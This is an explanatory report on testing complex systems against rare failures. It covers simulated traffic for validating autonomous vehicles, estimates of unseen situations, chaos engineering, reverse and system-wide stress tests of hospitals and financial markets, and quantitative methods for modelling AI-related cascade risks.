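In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole streams of traffic. They trained a neural network to decide when a simulated car near the tested vehicle should make a dangerous move, and which one. The rest of the time, all the cars drove as people normally do.

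Almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary driving, so a learning program gets hardly any useful feedback. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps. A program trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data made no progress.

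On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million tests of 400 metres each in ordinary traffic, and in one of every 312 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result from simulated ordinary traffic. They separately assume that this traffic resembles traffic on real roads, because they built it from recorded driving.

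In October 2026, a group that includes several of the same researchers published a test of a complete driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). They do not expect it to match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They first gave it something like a driving test, covering 14 skills. To test how it responds to a car that cuts in, they took 11,701 recorded cases and calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each. They left out those that required harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed, because a crash there would reveal little about the software.

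Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases, and when an oncoming car strayed into its lane, it hit the car in 71%. These percentages are higher than they would be on the road because the researchers chose more high-risk cases. In the second part of the test, the software drove through trained traffic in a simulated town. After weighting, it had about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers.

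The tests also found problems the researchers had not known about. At certain roundabouts, the software failed to find its way and stopped unexpectedly. The researchers reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

### How realistic is the simulated traffic?

In the same study, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in crash records from Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the researchers adjusted the frequency of human errors in the simulation to fit real crash statistics, assuming that doubling how often drivers make an error also doubles the crashes it causes. A simulator tuned to a crash rate should reproduce that rate, so the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. A harder test would be to predict something not used in the tuning, such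 as crashes in another city. Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at traffic lights.

Errors in the simulated traffic matter more when the claimed difference in safety is small. Modest errors cannot explain a thousandfold difference between Autoware and human drivers, but they could easily reverse the result if a company claimed that its cars were 20% safer than people.

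Other recent work tries to make the dangerous scenes themselves more believable. A search that may move the other cars freely often produces behaviour that no driver would show, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, observe. Learning dangerous scenes directly from recordings is also difficult, because recordings contain so few of them, according to *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026). Researchers have found several ways around this:

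- Gong and colleagues train a model to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones, using both simulated and real data.
- *SaFeR* (2026) lets the dangerous car choose only from moves that a model of human driving considers likely. It did better than the methods it was compared with on both of its measures of realism.
- *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

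The crash-based work distinguishes between realistic behaviour and a realistic mix of scenes. Testers looking for faults only need scenes that could happen, but to calculate a crash rate they also need to know how often those scenes happen. For example, believable footage of a truck losing its load can expose a fault in the software even if nobody knows how many trucks lose their loads each year.

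Self-driving car companies can now simulate situations their cars have never encountered. In February, Waymo (2026) presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's examples of very rare events include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that most such simulators are trained only on a company's own driving data, which limits them to situations its cars have encountered. Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce laser sensor readings as well as camera images.

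A generated scene can look realistic to a person but still give the car's sensors the wrong readings. For example, water that looks convincing on camera may reflect the simulated laser beams differently from real water, and internet videos contain no laser readings to check this against. Engineers can compare generated floods with recordings from real floods, but they can't do the same for tornadoes because nobody has recordings from a robotaxi near one.

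Generating a scene is also not enough. Flooded streets were among the situations The Decoder listed in February, yet Waymo's cars still had trouble with floods in May and November. The simulator may have helped Waymo improve its cars in the meantime, but a tester who simulates one car in one flooded street learns little about how a whole fleet copes when many streets flood at once.

### What "unforeseen" can mean in a simulation

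Even a few features can combine in more ways than anyone could list. If a street scene has ten features with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, different scenes. A search can find a dangerous one that no engineer had imagined.

Simulation cannot find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator. The cut-in test for Autoware varies only the distance between the two cars and the difference in their speeds, so it can find dangerous combinations of those two values but not a hazard like a ladder falling off the car in front. *RiskFlow* (2026) notes that earlier search methods generally rely on such predefined lists of what can vary.

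The aircraft simulator had similar gaps, which can hide real failures or produce unrealistic ones. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed ACAS X after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a collision caused by a pilot ignoring the advice. The simulator also left out the early warnings about nearby traffic that make pilots more careful. Lee and colleagues conclude that some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer in reality than in their model.

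When a system has many members, the most important things missing from a simulator may be those the members share. A simulator with one robotaxi and a dark traffic light could not have shown the queue for remote helpers that formed during the San Francisco blackout. If engineers add the helpers and the rest of the fleet, they can use the same search methods to find conditions that overload the helpers. A control diagram from STPA is a good guide to what the simulator should contain, and a trial on the live service can reveal some of what is still missing.

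The search also depends on how the engineers define failure. They don't need to know in advance how a loss could happen, but they have to specify which losses to look for. In the skills test for Autoware, only collisions counted, so a car that stopped in a roundabout without being hit would have passed. An engineer who wants to find traffic jams has to reward the search when it produces blocked lanes or late ambulances.

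### How often will something new appear?

An automotive standard, ISO 21448, asks developers to search for hazardous scenarios that they don't yet know about. It would help them to have an estimate of how much they have not seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives one without any knowledge of what the unseen situations are:

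probability that the next situation is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of situations in the log, and f₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If a company has logged 10,000 situations and 12 of them are the only one of their type, the probability that the next situation is of a new type is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. The company can expect about one new type in the next 1,000 situations.

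If we remove one situation from the log at random, the chance that its type appears nowhere else in the log is exactly 12 in 10,000, because only 12 situations are the sole example of their type. The next situation on the road has nearly the same chance of being a new type, as long as it comes from the same source as those in the log. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes that source as an urn of coloured balls from which someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back.

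The result depends on how finely situations are divided into types. A log soon covers "rain", but nearly every situation is new if "heavy rain at night with a cyclist on the left" is its own type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the estimate to types that a system has seen too rarely to learn well. Using finely divided data from wearable motion sensors, they calculate that about 95% of situations belong to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis code, and take this as a sign that the problem is general. A simpler explanation is that both datasets were small for the number of types, so few types could have reached five examples.

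A 0.12% probability of meeting a new type is also not the chance of a crash, because the new type could be a harmless parade float or a collapsed bridge. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by how much harm it could do, but the weight for a type nobody has seen would be a guess.

The estimate is no longer valid when conditions change, because the log then comes from a different set of situations than the cars will meet. A log from a dry summer gives no basis for estimating how many new situations the first winter storm will bring. The same is true when a company expands to another city, other road users start to behave differently around its cars, or a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

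The formula can also go wrong when many cars meet the same event. If 800 cars each log a dark traffic light during one blackout, the formula treats dark traffic lights as a familiar type of event with 800 examples, although the city has had only one blackout. The company can avoid this by counting the blackout as a single event, but it will then have far fewer than 10,000 events and a much less precise estimate.

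### What monitoring on the road adds

Because a log records past conditions, Pal and colleagues recommend calculating the estimate before release and watching for changes afterward. In the example, the company should find no more than about 12 new types in the next 10,000 situations. If it finds 40, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, and conditions have probably changed. The company can then limit where the cars drive, add the new types to the simulator, and run the search again.

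For this to work, the cars must recognise when something is new. Software that assigns every object to the most similar known category will log a horse-drawn carriage as a van, and the count of new types will stay misleadingly low. Some monitoring programs score each input for how unusual it is, so that people can examine the strangest cases. These programs detect strange images more readily than strange combinations of ordinary things, such as a fire engine behind a robotaxi that is waiting for a confirmation.

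Monitoring also finds a new situation only after at least one car has met it. This is acceptable if the first encounter usually ends in a harmless stop, but much less so if it could kill someone. Each car's own log might show only a pause at an intersection, so to notice a jam early, the company must also track the whole fleet, for example by counting the stopped cars and measuring how long they have waited for help.

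## How are stress tests run on live services, firms and markets?

A stress test is a trial of a system under conditions harsher or stranger than normal. To learn how people will act, organisers have to include them in the test, because simulated people follow rules that a programmer wrote. A robotaxi company, for example, can't use a simulator to learn whether a dispatcher will get through on its hotline or whether a manager will suspend the service in time.

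### From a service to a scenario

The organisers first choose a service that must survive, rather than a single organisation, because the service may depend on several organisations. They then set the longest interruption they can accept. For example, a city that wants fire engines to reach every street might decide that no street can stay blocked for more than five minutes. British financial regulators call such a limit an impact tolerance. Without one, participants could call any result acceptable.

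Everyone then gets the same facts about the shock, such as a power cut across a third of the city at 5 PM with patchy phone coverage, and describes what they would do. The robotaxi company would recall its cars to their depots. Dispatchers would phone the company about blocked streets. The transport agency would close two main roads to everyone except ambulances and fire engines.

Each answer is sensible by itself. Before the second round, the organisers combine the answers and find that the recalled cars need the two closed roads, and that dispatchers would make more calls than the hotline can take. They describe this situation to the participants and ask them to respond again. They also record every assumption that failed, such as the company's belief that the roads would be open, and assign someone to fix each one.

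A test can also show that the tolerance needs changing. In 2022 the Bank of England asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model an event that damaged payment data. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, its Financial Policy Committee revised the tolerance for payments as a result. The test also showed that firms need both a backup route for payments and ways to limit the harm when a payment doesn't arrive, such as giving the customer credit.

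### Talking through an emergency

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency while a facilitator announces new developments. It puts no patients or passengers at risk, and it can reveal that two departments are planning to use the same spare generator, or that nobody on duty at weekends has the authority to switch off an AI system.

A discussion-based exercise can miss problems because participants only describe what they would do. A manager who says "I would call the supplier" won't discover that the number is out of date. Organisers can make the exercise harder by having the manager place the call, or by having staff work for an hour without their software.

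Many firms have done little stress testing. More than nine in ten banking executives told KPMG (2026) that they could withstand a large AI disruption, but around half had tested this only once and more than a quarter had never tested it. KPMG sells advice on such preparations, so it has an interest in reporting a gap, but an untested plan is still weak grounds for confidence.

### Breaking a small part on purpose

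Chaos engineering tests a service while it is running. Engineers at Netflix developed it after moving their video service to Amazon's data centres. One early tool, Chaos Monkey, switched off servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to respond. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016), an experiment starts from a measurable expectation of normal behaviour. Netflix used the number of videos viewers started each second, which followed a regular daily pattern. The engineers then introduced a fault and checked whether the number departed from that pattern.

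A robotaxi company could design an experiment like this:

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | 95% of cars that ask for help leave the traffic lane within two minutes |
| Fault | Helpers' answers arrive one minute late |
| Limited area of effect | Eight cars out of 800, on quiet streets in mid-morning |
| Stop rule | End the delay if any car waits three minutes or an emergency vehicle approaches |

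The experiment might show that waiting cars choose bad places to stop, but it would not reproduce the December jam, because eight slow answers add little to the helpers' work. An experiment small enough to be safe may be too small to start a cascade. The company could partly solve this by shrinking the safeguard too, for instance by giving 80 cars only a tenth of the usual helpers. That would reveal the queue, but not how hundreds of stopped cars affect traffic.

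Netflix also runs much larger exercises that move all viewers out of one of Amazon's cloud regions. When a real fault hit Amazon's largest region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its practice. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how Netflix would have fared without that practice.

Engineers should not inject a fault whose effects they cannot reverse, such as a wrong answer about a real patient. They can instead test a copy of the system on recorded cases. Similarly, the researchers who planted errors in teams of AI agents used artificial tasks.

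### Working back from a hospital's worst evening

A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous outcome and works back to what could produce it. British regulators have required banks to run such tests since 2010. The method also suits a hospital that buys its AI tools for triage, scheduling and patient records from three companies that all send their requests to the same provider's model.

The hospital's managers define ruin as 40 patients in the emergency department not yet assessed by a nurse, the point at which they would have to turn ambulances away. The following figures are invented. Every hour 20 patients arrive, and two nurses each need five minutes per patient, so together they can assess 24 an hour. Losing the triage tool adds three minutes per patient, and losing the records tool adds two. Without the scheduling tool, one nurse spends half the time phoning other departments about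 beds and scans.

If all three tools stop, each assessment takes ten minutes, and the hospital has the equivalent of one and a half nurses:

1.5 × 60 ÷ 10 = 9 patients an hour

The queue then grows by 11 patients an hour and reaches 40 after about 3.6 hours.

| Situation | Patients assessed per hour | Hours until 40 are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tool stops | 18 | 20 |
| Records tool stops | 17 | 14 |
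| Triage tool stops | 15 | 8 |
| All three stop | 9 | 3.6 |
| All three stop, and a third nurse arrives after two hours | 9, then 15 | 5.6 |

Suppose the hospital wants to withstand a four-hour outage. It would comfortably pass if each tool were tested separately, but it would fail a joint test of the tools. Having a third nurse on call would be enough for it to pass the joint test.

The managers then ask what could stop all three tools for that long. The provider's data centre could fail, the provider could suspend the account, or the hospital's own security staff could cut the connection after hearing of a break-in at the provider. The last cause is easy to miss because the staff would be following their instructions.

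A worse failure involves no outage. The provider updates its model, and the new version underrates chest pain that patients describe in unusual words. The triage tool gives such a patient low priority, the records tool leaves an old heart problem out of its summary, and the scheduling tool books a late scan. A nurse who compares the tools finds that they agree. An impact tolerance measured in hours of interruption would not detect this problem, so the hospital also needs a limit on wrong answers and a set of past cases to run through all three tools after every update.

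Restarting the tools doesn't end the emergency either. After 3.6 hours, nurses would have assessed about 33 patients on paper, and the records tool's summaries would be incomplete until someone entered those notes. In *Frontier and agentic AI*, the Dubai Financial Services Authority similarly says that financial institutions should aim for trusted recovery, meaning they can rely on their data as well as switch the service back on.

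### Fifty firms and one market shock

When a financial firm acts to protect itself, it can create problems for other firms, and testing one firm alone cannot show this. The Bank of England (2024) therefore asked around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would respond to the same imagined crisis. It describes this exercise, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, as the first of its kind in the world.

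The scenario covered ten business days after a sudden rise in geopolitical tension. Yields on gilts, which are UK government bonds, rose by 1.15 percentage points, so gilt prices fell. The extra interest that investors demand on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. Participants worked out their losses and described what they would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank combined the answers, made the scenario harsher where the answers implied further stress, and asked participants to respond again.

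Firms other than banks had to provide about £94 billion in cash or securities to cover falls in the value of their investments. Many expected to raise cash through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, and more than half of the fund managers listed extra repo as an option for urgent needs. But the banks' answers showed that over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have granted the extra loan. The banks had enough money but worried about which borrower might default next. If the firms had run separate stress tests, a fund could have counted on a loan that a bank would have thought it prudent to refuse.

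In the exercise, a safeguard also set off a cascade of asset sales. Many British pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which often borrow to match the schemes' future payments. After a fall in gilt prices nearly overwhelmed these funds in 2022, regulators made them hold larger buffers. In the exercise, the buffers absorbed the first losses, but to refill them within days, the funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. The schemes raised most of it by selling assets, often under standing instructions to sell regardless of price.

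Some of these assets were corporate bonds, which insurers and other investors were also selling. Investors wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of sterling corporate bonds, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England calls this a "jump to illiquidity", because prices would have to fall fast before enough buyers appeared. The larger buffers had protected the gilt market but shifted some of the pressure to corporate bonds.

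Participants erred on the side of caution when they estimated how much extra security clearing houses would demand. The median estimate from the clearing houses' members was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many participants had scaled up what happened in earlier crises. Doing the same in a different kind of crisis could produce estimates that are far too low.

The gilt market held up in the exercise, but that result was partly out of date when the Bank published it in November 2024. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a 10% cut in lending to them could now add as much as £5 billion of gilt sales to the £4.7 billion in the exercise, enough to exhaust banks' remaining willingness to buy.

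The answers were also only statements of intent, and the Bank acknowledges that bankers might buy less in a real crisis than they said they would. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, notes that the gilt and gilt repo markets have functioned well. This agrees with the finding about gilts but doesn't test the one about corporate bonds.

### AI in the current exercise and the next one

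The second system-wide exercise concerns private markets, in which funds buy companies or lend to them without using a public exchange. It has 46 voluntary participants. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out its five-year scenario, which begins with a breakdown in global trade. British output falls by 4%, and the Bank's interest rate peaks at 7%.

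In the scenario, investors expect AI to disrupt software companies, so they mark down those with the weakest defences against competition. Meanwhile, expensive energy and a shortage of hardware slow the development of new models, which delays the productivity gains that other companies were counting on. Shares in British technology companies lose half their value. No AI system makes a bad decision or stops working in the scenario, so the exercise won't show whether trading agents would all sell at once.

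After the first round, participants receive a summary of how the others acted and may change their answers. The Bank of England planned to share interim findings later in 2026 and publish its final report in 2027. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* reports that members of the House of Lords wanted faster results but that the Bank kept to its timetable. An exercise this slow can easily fall behind events, as the first exercise did with hedge funds.

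The next exercise might deal with AI directly. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quoted an unnamed source who said turmoil caused by AI was one option. A second source said nobody had decided anything, and a third said there were other candidates.

The Bank has, however, committed to an AI scenario in a separate test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and outages. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include threats from the most capable AI models. This year's test concerns the loss of a cloud provider, and the industry rehearsed a similar event in October. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI trading agents by letting them manage portfolios in simulated markets,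 according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These simulations can show whether agents tend to herd, but not whether a firm's managers would switch them off.

### How severe is "plausible"?

The Bank describes the shocks in both exercises as "severe but plausible", a standard phrase in financial stress testing. Critics object that people judge plausibility by what has already happened. In *Antifragile* (2012), the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb points out that the worst event on record was, when it occurred, worse than anything before it. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament that yields on 30-year gilts rose more than twice as far over four days in September 2022 as in any comparable period since 2000. A stress test based on the largest previous rise in that period would have prepared funds for less than half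 of the increase.

Firms may also prefer a mild scenario. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, recalls asking banks before the financial crisis why their scenarios were so mild. One banker replied that staff had no incentive to run harsher ones, because if one came true they would lose their bonuses or jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

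Those who defend the criterion reply that a limit is needed before anyone can act on a result. Every bank fails if all its borrowers default, and that tells its managers nothing about how much capital to hold. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), Breuer and colleagues propose to fix the limit first and then let a computer find the most damaging scenario within it. They measure how far a scenario lies from normal conditions. For two quantities that move by x and y standard deviations and have a correlation of r, this distance is:

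d = √[(x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)]

Suppose that gilt yields and the extra interest on corporate bonds have a correlation of −0.5, because nervous investors often sell corporate bonds and buy gilts. If yields fall by three standard deviations while the extra interest rises by three, d is about 3.5. If both rise by three, d is 6. A tester who allowed distances up to 4 would keep the first scenario and reject the second.

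The method prevents anyone from quietly choosing a harmless scenario, but it still relies on the past because it uses a historical correlation. Both quantities rose together in March 2020, when investors sold even gilts to raise cash. The Bank's first exercise deliberately combined the two rises. Each was close to a historical peak, so the scenario was unprecedented mainly in its combination. This lets testers go beyond experience without inventing implausible numbers.

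The argument over which shocks are plausible matters most when protection is expensive and the amount needed depends on the size of the shock, as with bank capital. It matters less for the hospital, because the third nurse helps whether the tools are lost to a fire, a billing dispute or a break-in. Its managers can assume that the tools are gone and argue only about how long the hospital should be able to manage without them.

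### Banks that passed and then failed

Stress tests have a poor record as forecasts. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but that November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the 2011 test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia kept a capital ratio of 10.4% under stress, more than twice the pass mark. Governments had to rescue it three months later. The test measured whether Dexia had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia ran short of funding when other institutions stopped lending to it.

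Some tests fail because nobody keeps them up to date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance much of the American mortgage market, passed their regulator's stress test until 2008, the year the government took them over. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator had left its statistical model of mortgage defaults unchanged for years while lending changed.

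Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-Testing Macro Stress Testing*, knew of no system-wide test that had identified the main weaknesses before the 2007 crisis. They consider such tests poor at early warning but useful for managing a crisis once it has begun. The best example is from 2009, when American supervisors tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in capital. Most did so within months, and confidence in the banks recovered. But the recovery can't be attributed to the test alone, because the government had also promised to supply any capital that investors would not.

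A correct warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. In July 2004, Louisiana officials worked through an imagined hurricane that flooded New Orleans and left many residents stranded. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before the officials had finished the resulting plans. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's own tests showed that it could run short of cash. According to the Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, the bank's managers switched to milder assumptions, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's main stress test did not yet cover the bank and would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the 2022 scenario assumed that long-term interest rates would fall, but they rose.

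These cases can't show how often stress tests work, because prevented failures can't be counted. Even when a remedy seems to work, as the LDI funds' buffers do, it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. Regulators required the buffers only after the 2022 crisis, and have so far seen their effect on a severe shock only in an exercise. A hospital can gather better evidence by putting the third nurse on call, repeating the same test and timing the nurse's arrival.

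## Can the chance and size of a cascade be put into numbers?

The hospital with three AI tools could put a third nurse on call without knowing how likely an outage was, but it would need an estimate to decide whether the money would be better spent on a contract with a second model provider. Analysts have several ways to make such an estimate. For a cascade, the result is usually a wide range, but even a wide range can show which of two safeguards removes more risk.

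### A chain of three uncertain steps

Scenario-based estimation follows one path from a triggering event to a harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk as a product:

risk = frequency of the trigger × probability that the whole chain follows × size of the harm

Experts estimate each step given the earlier ones, as in an event tree. Take the danger that a blackout jams a robotaxi fleet and someone dies because an ambulance can't get through:

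| Step | Lowest plausible value (invented) | Highest plausible value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A large blackout hits the city in a given year | 2% | 20% |
| The blackout jams the fleet | 5% | 50% |
| The jam delays an ambulance and someone dies as a result | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying the lowest values gives a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 100. The product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, even though each step is uncertain by at most a factor of ten.

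A single best guess would hide this. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the three values and repeats this many thousands of times. The results below assume that a blackout chance between 2% and 4% is as likely as one between 4% and 8%, and treat the other ranges the same way.

| Assumption | Middle result | Range that holds 90% of results | Top of range ÷ bottom |
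|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the three steps are unrelated | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 470 | 46 |
| Anyone too low on one step is equally too low on the others | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 140 | 500 |
| Errors are unrelated, and the company has rehearsed 100 blackouts | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 520 | 25 |

In the first row, the range is much narrower than a factor of 1,000 because the three values are rarely all extreme in the same direction. This reasoning fails if one optimistic analyst set all three, so Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a run from the same expert. The average in the first row is about 1 in 1,700, nearly twice the middle result, because a few high values pull it up. An insurer estimating the expected cost should use the average.

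The third row adds evidence from 100 blackouts that the company rehearses with real helpers and simulated cars. The fleet jams in 20 of them. If the rehearsals resemble real blackouts, the chance of a jam is now between roughly 14% and 27%. The total is still uncertain by a factor of 25, and unlimited rehearsals would only reduce that to 23, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the other two steps. The company would learn more by studying what happens to patients when ambulances arrive late.

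### Asking experts for the numbers

Murray and colleagues developed their method mainly for cyberattacks. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They start with attacks that make little or no use of AI, for which records exist, and then ask experts how much AI would change each figure. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to write a certain kind of malware if its AI model can solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder.

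The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised answers.

This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts went through the procedure for one scenario, and the researchers tried using language models as substitute experts to produce estimates at scale. One human expert then checked the models' answers for implausible values.

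Murray and colleagues report that a language model's estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on which of two cybersecurity benchmarks it used to judge an AI system's skill. The model's reasoning and trends closely matched those of one of two human groups. The estimates appear consistent, but they could still all be wrong.

The researchers also tested one human reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they sent. The expert objected to all three and was clearly reading carefully, but one person's objections to planted errors are weak evidence that the other nine values were right.

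A more basic limit is that Murray and colleagues do not claim the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They also leave out the usual allowance for unmodelled paths, so those paths add nothing to the total, as in a fault tree.

### Networks that learn from new evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes happening or not happening. When someone learns that one event has happened, they can use the network to recalculate the probabilities of the others.

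Suppose that 20% of blackouts are large. In a large blackout, the robotaxi company's remote helpers fall behind with a probability of 50%, and its emergency hotline goes unanswered with a probability of 50%. In a small blackout, each has a probability of 5%. Before anyone knows the size of the blackout, the chance that the helpers are behind is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

A dispatcher now calls the hotline and gets no answer. Large blackouts cause 0.10 of the 0.14 chance of an unanswered call, so the probability that this blackout is large rises from 20% to 71%. The chance that the helpers are behind rises too:

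0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

The dispatcher has learned something about the helpers without any direct information about them. A plain chain of multiplied steps cannot represent this.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want to use such networks to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. AI companies have published limits of this kind, but most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which two evaluators could easily interpret differently. As an example, Jackson and colleagues break phishing down into measurable factors, such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them and how many they can send. They also include defences in the network. The paper illustrates the approach but does not propose a definitive limit.

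The arrows in the standard form of these networks can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent cascades that feed back on themselves. A robotaxi jam, for example, makes itself worse when stopped cars cause more requests for help. An analyst can represent this by drawing a separate copy of each event for every minute, but the network grows quickly. The probability tables can also become large. An event with ten direct causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

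### Bands instead of exact odds

With so little data, an analyst may prefer to estimate only the order of magnitude. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, aiming to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in depth.

Assessors work through four categories: what the AI system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they ask what could go wrong if that one feature were as strong as it could plausibly get. They consider harm the system could do by succeeding at the wrong thing as well as harm from its errors.

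They then trace a path from the system to the harm and note how the risk changes along the way. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses. The small harms accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors adapt their practice to the software, until a whole group of patients receives worse care. Wisakanto and colleagues call these mechanisms propagation operators and list them. None of the other methods here has a ready-made set of terms for describing cascades.

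Each path gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Severity level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A fixed table combines the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The 90% range for the robotaxi chain, from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 470, spans three likelihood levels. Assessors who still disagree after comparing their reasons keep the highest well-supported estimate. The summary also shows only the highest level among the scenarios in each group. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk, but it makes ten separate scenarios at level 5 look the same as one. Readers can see the difference only in a second table, which counts the scenarios.

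The method comes as a spreadsheet, which was an early version undergoing its first user tests when the paper was published. The paper does not compare its risk levels with later events.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

The size of a cascade is often harder to estimate than its chance, because a few events can cause most of the damage. Insurers describe such losses with heavy-tailed distributions. One of the simplest is the Pareto distribution:

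P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α (alpha) determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If m is $1 million and α is 1.2, the average loss is $6 million, but one event in 250 costs more than $100 million. Under a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same average, only one event in 17 million would cost that much.

In this Pareto example, the most damaging 1% of events cause about 46% of the total damage. A company that has had 50 incidents has a 60% chance of having seen none of these events, so even accurate records could make the risk look much too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses, so the estimated total is probably too low when the tail is heavy.

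*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows how an average can mislead. It simulates a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Because there are few records of AI failures, Perrier borrows distributions from similar work done without AI and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. Companies would correct these estimates as they gathered data.

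Perrier connects the stages in two ways. The first uses a copula, a function that sets how strongly the results of separate stages move together. The second uses a Markov chain, in which the business moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The totals stand for cost or time in arbitrary units.

| Connection | Stages run by AI | Average total | Total exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
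|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Warehouse only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
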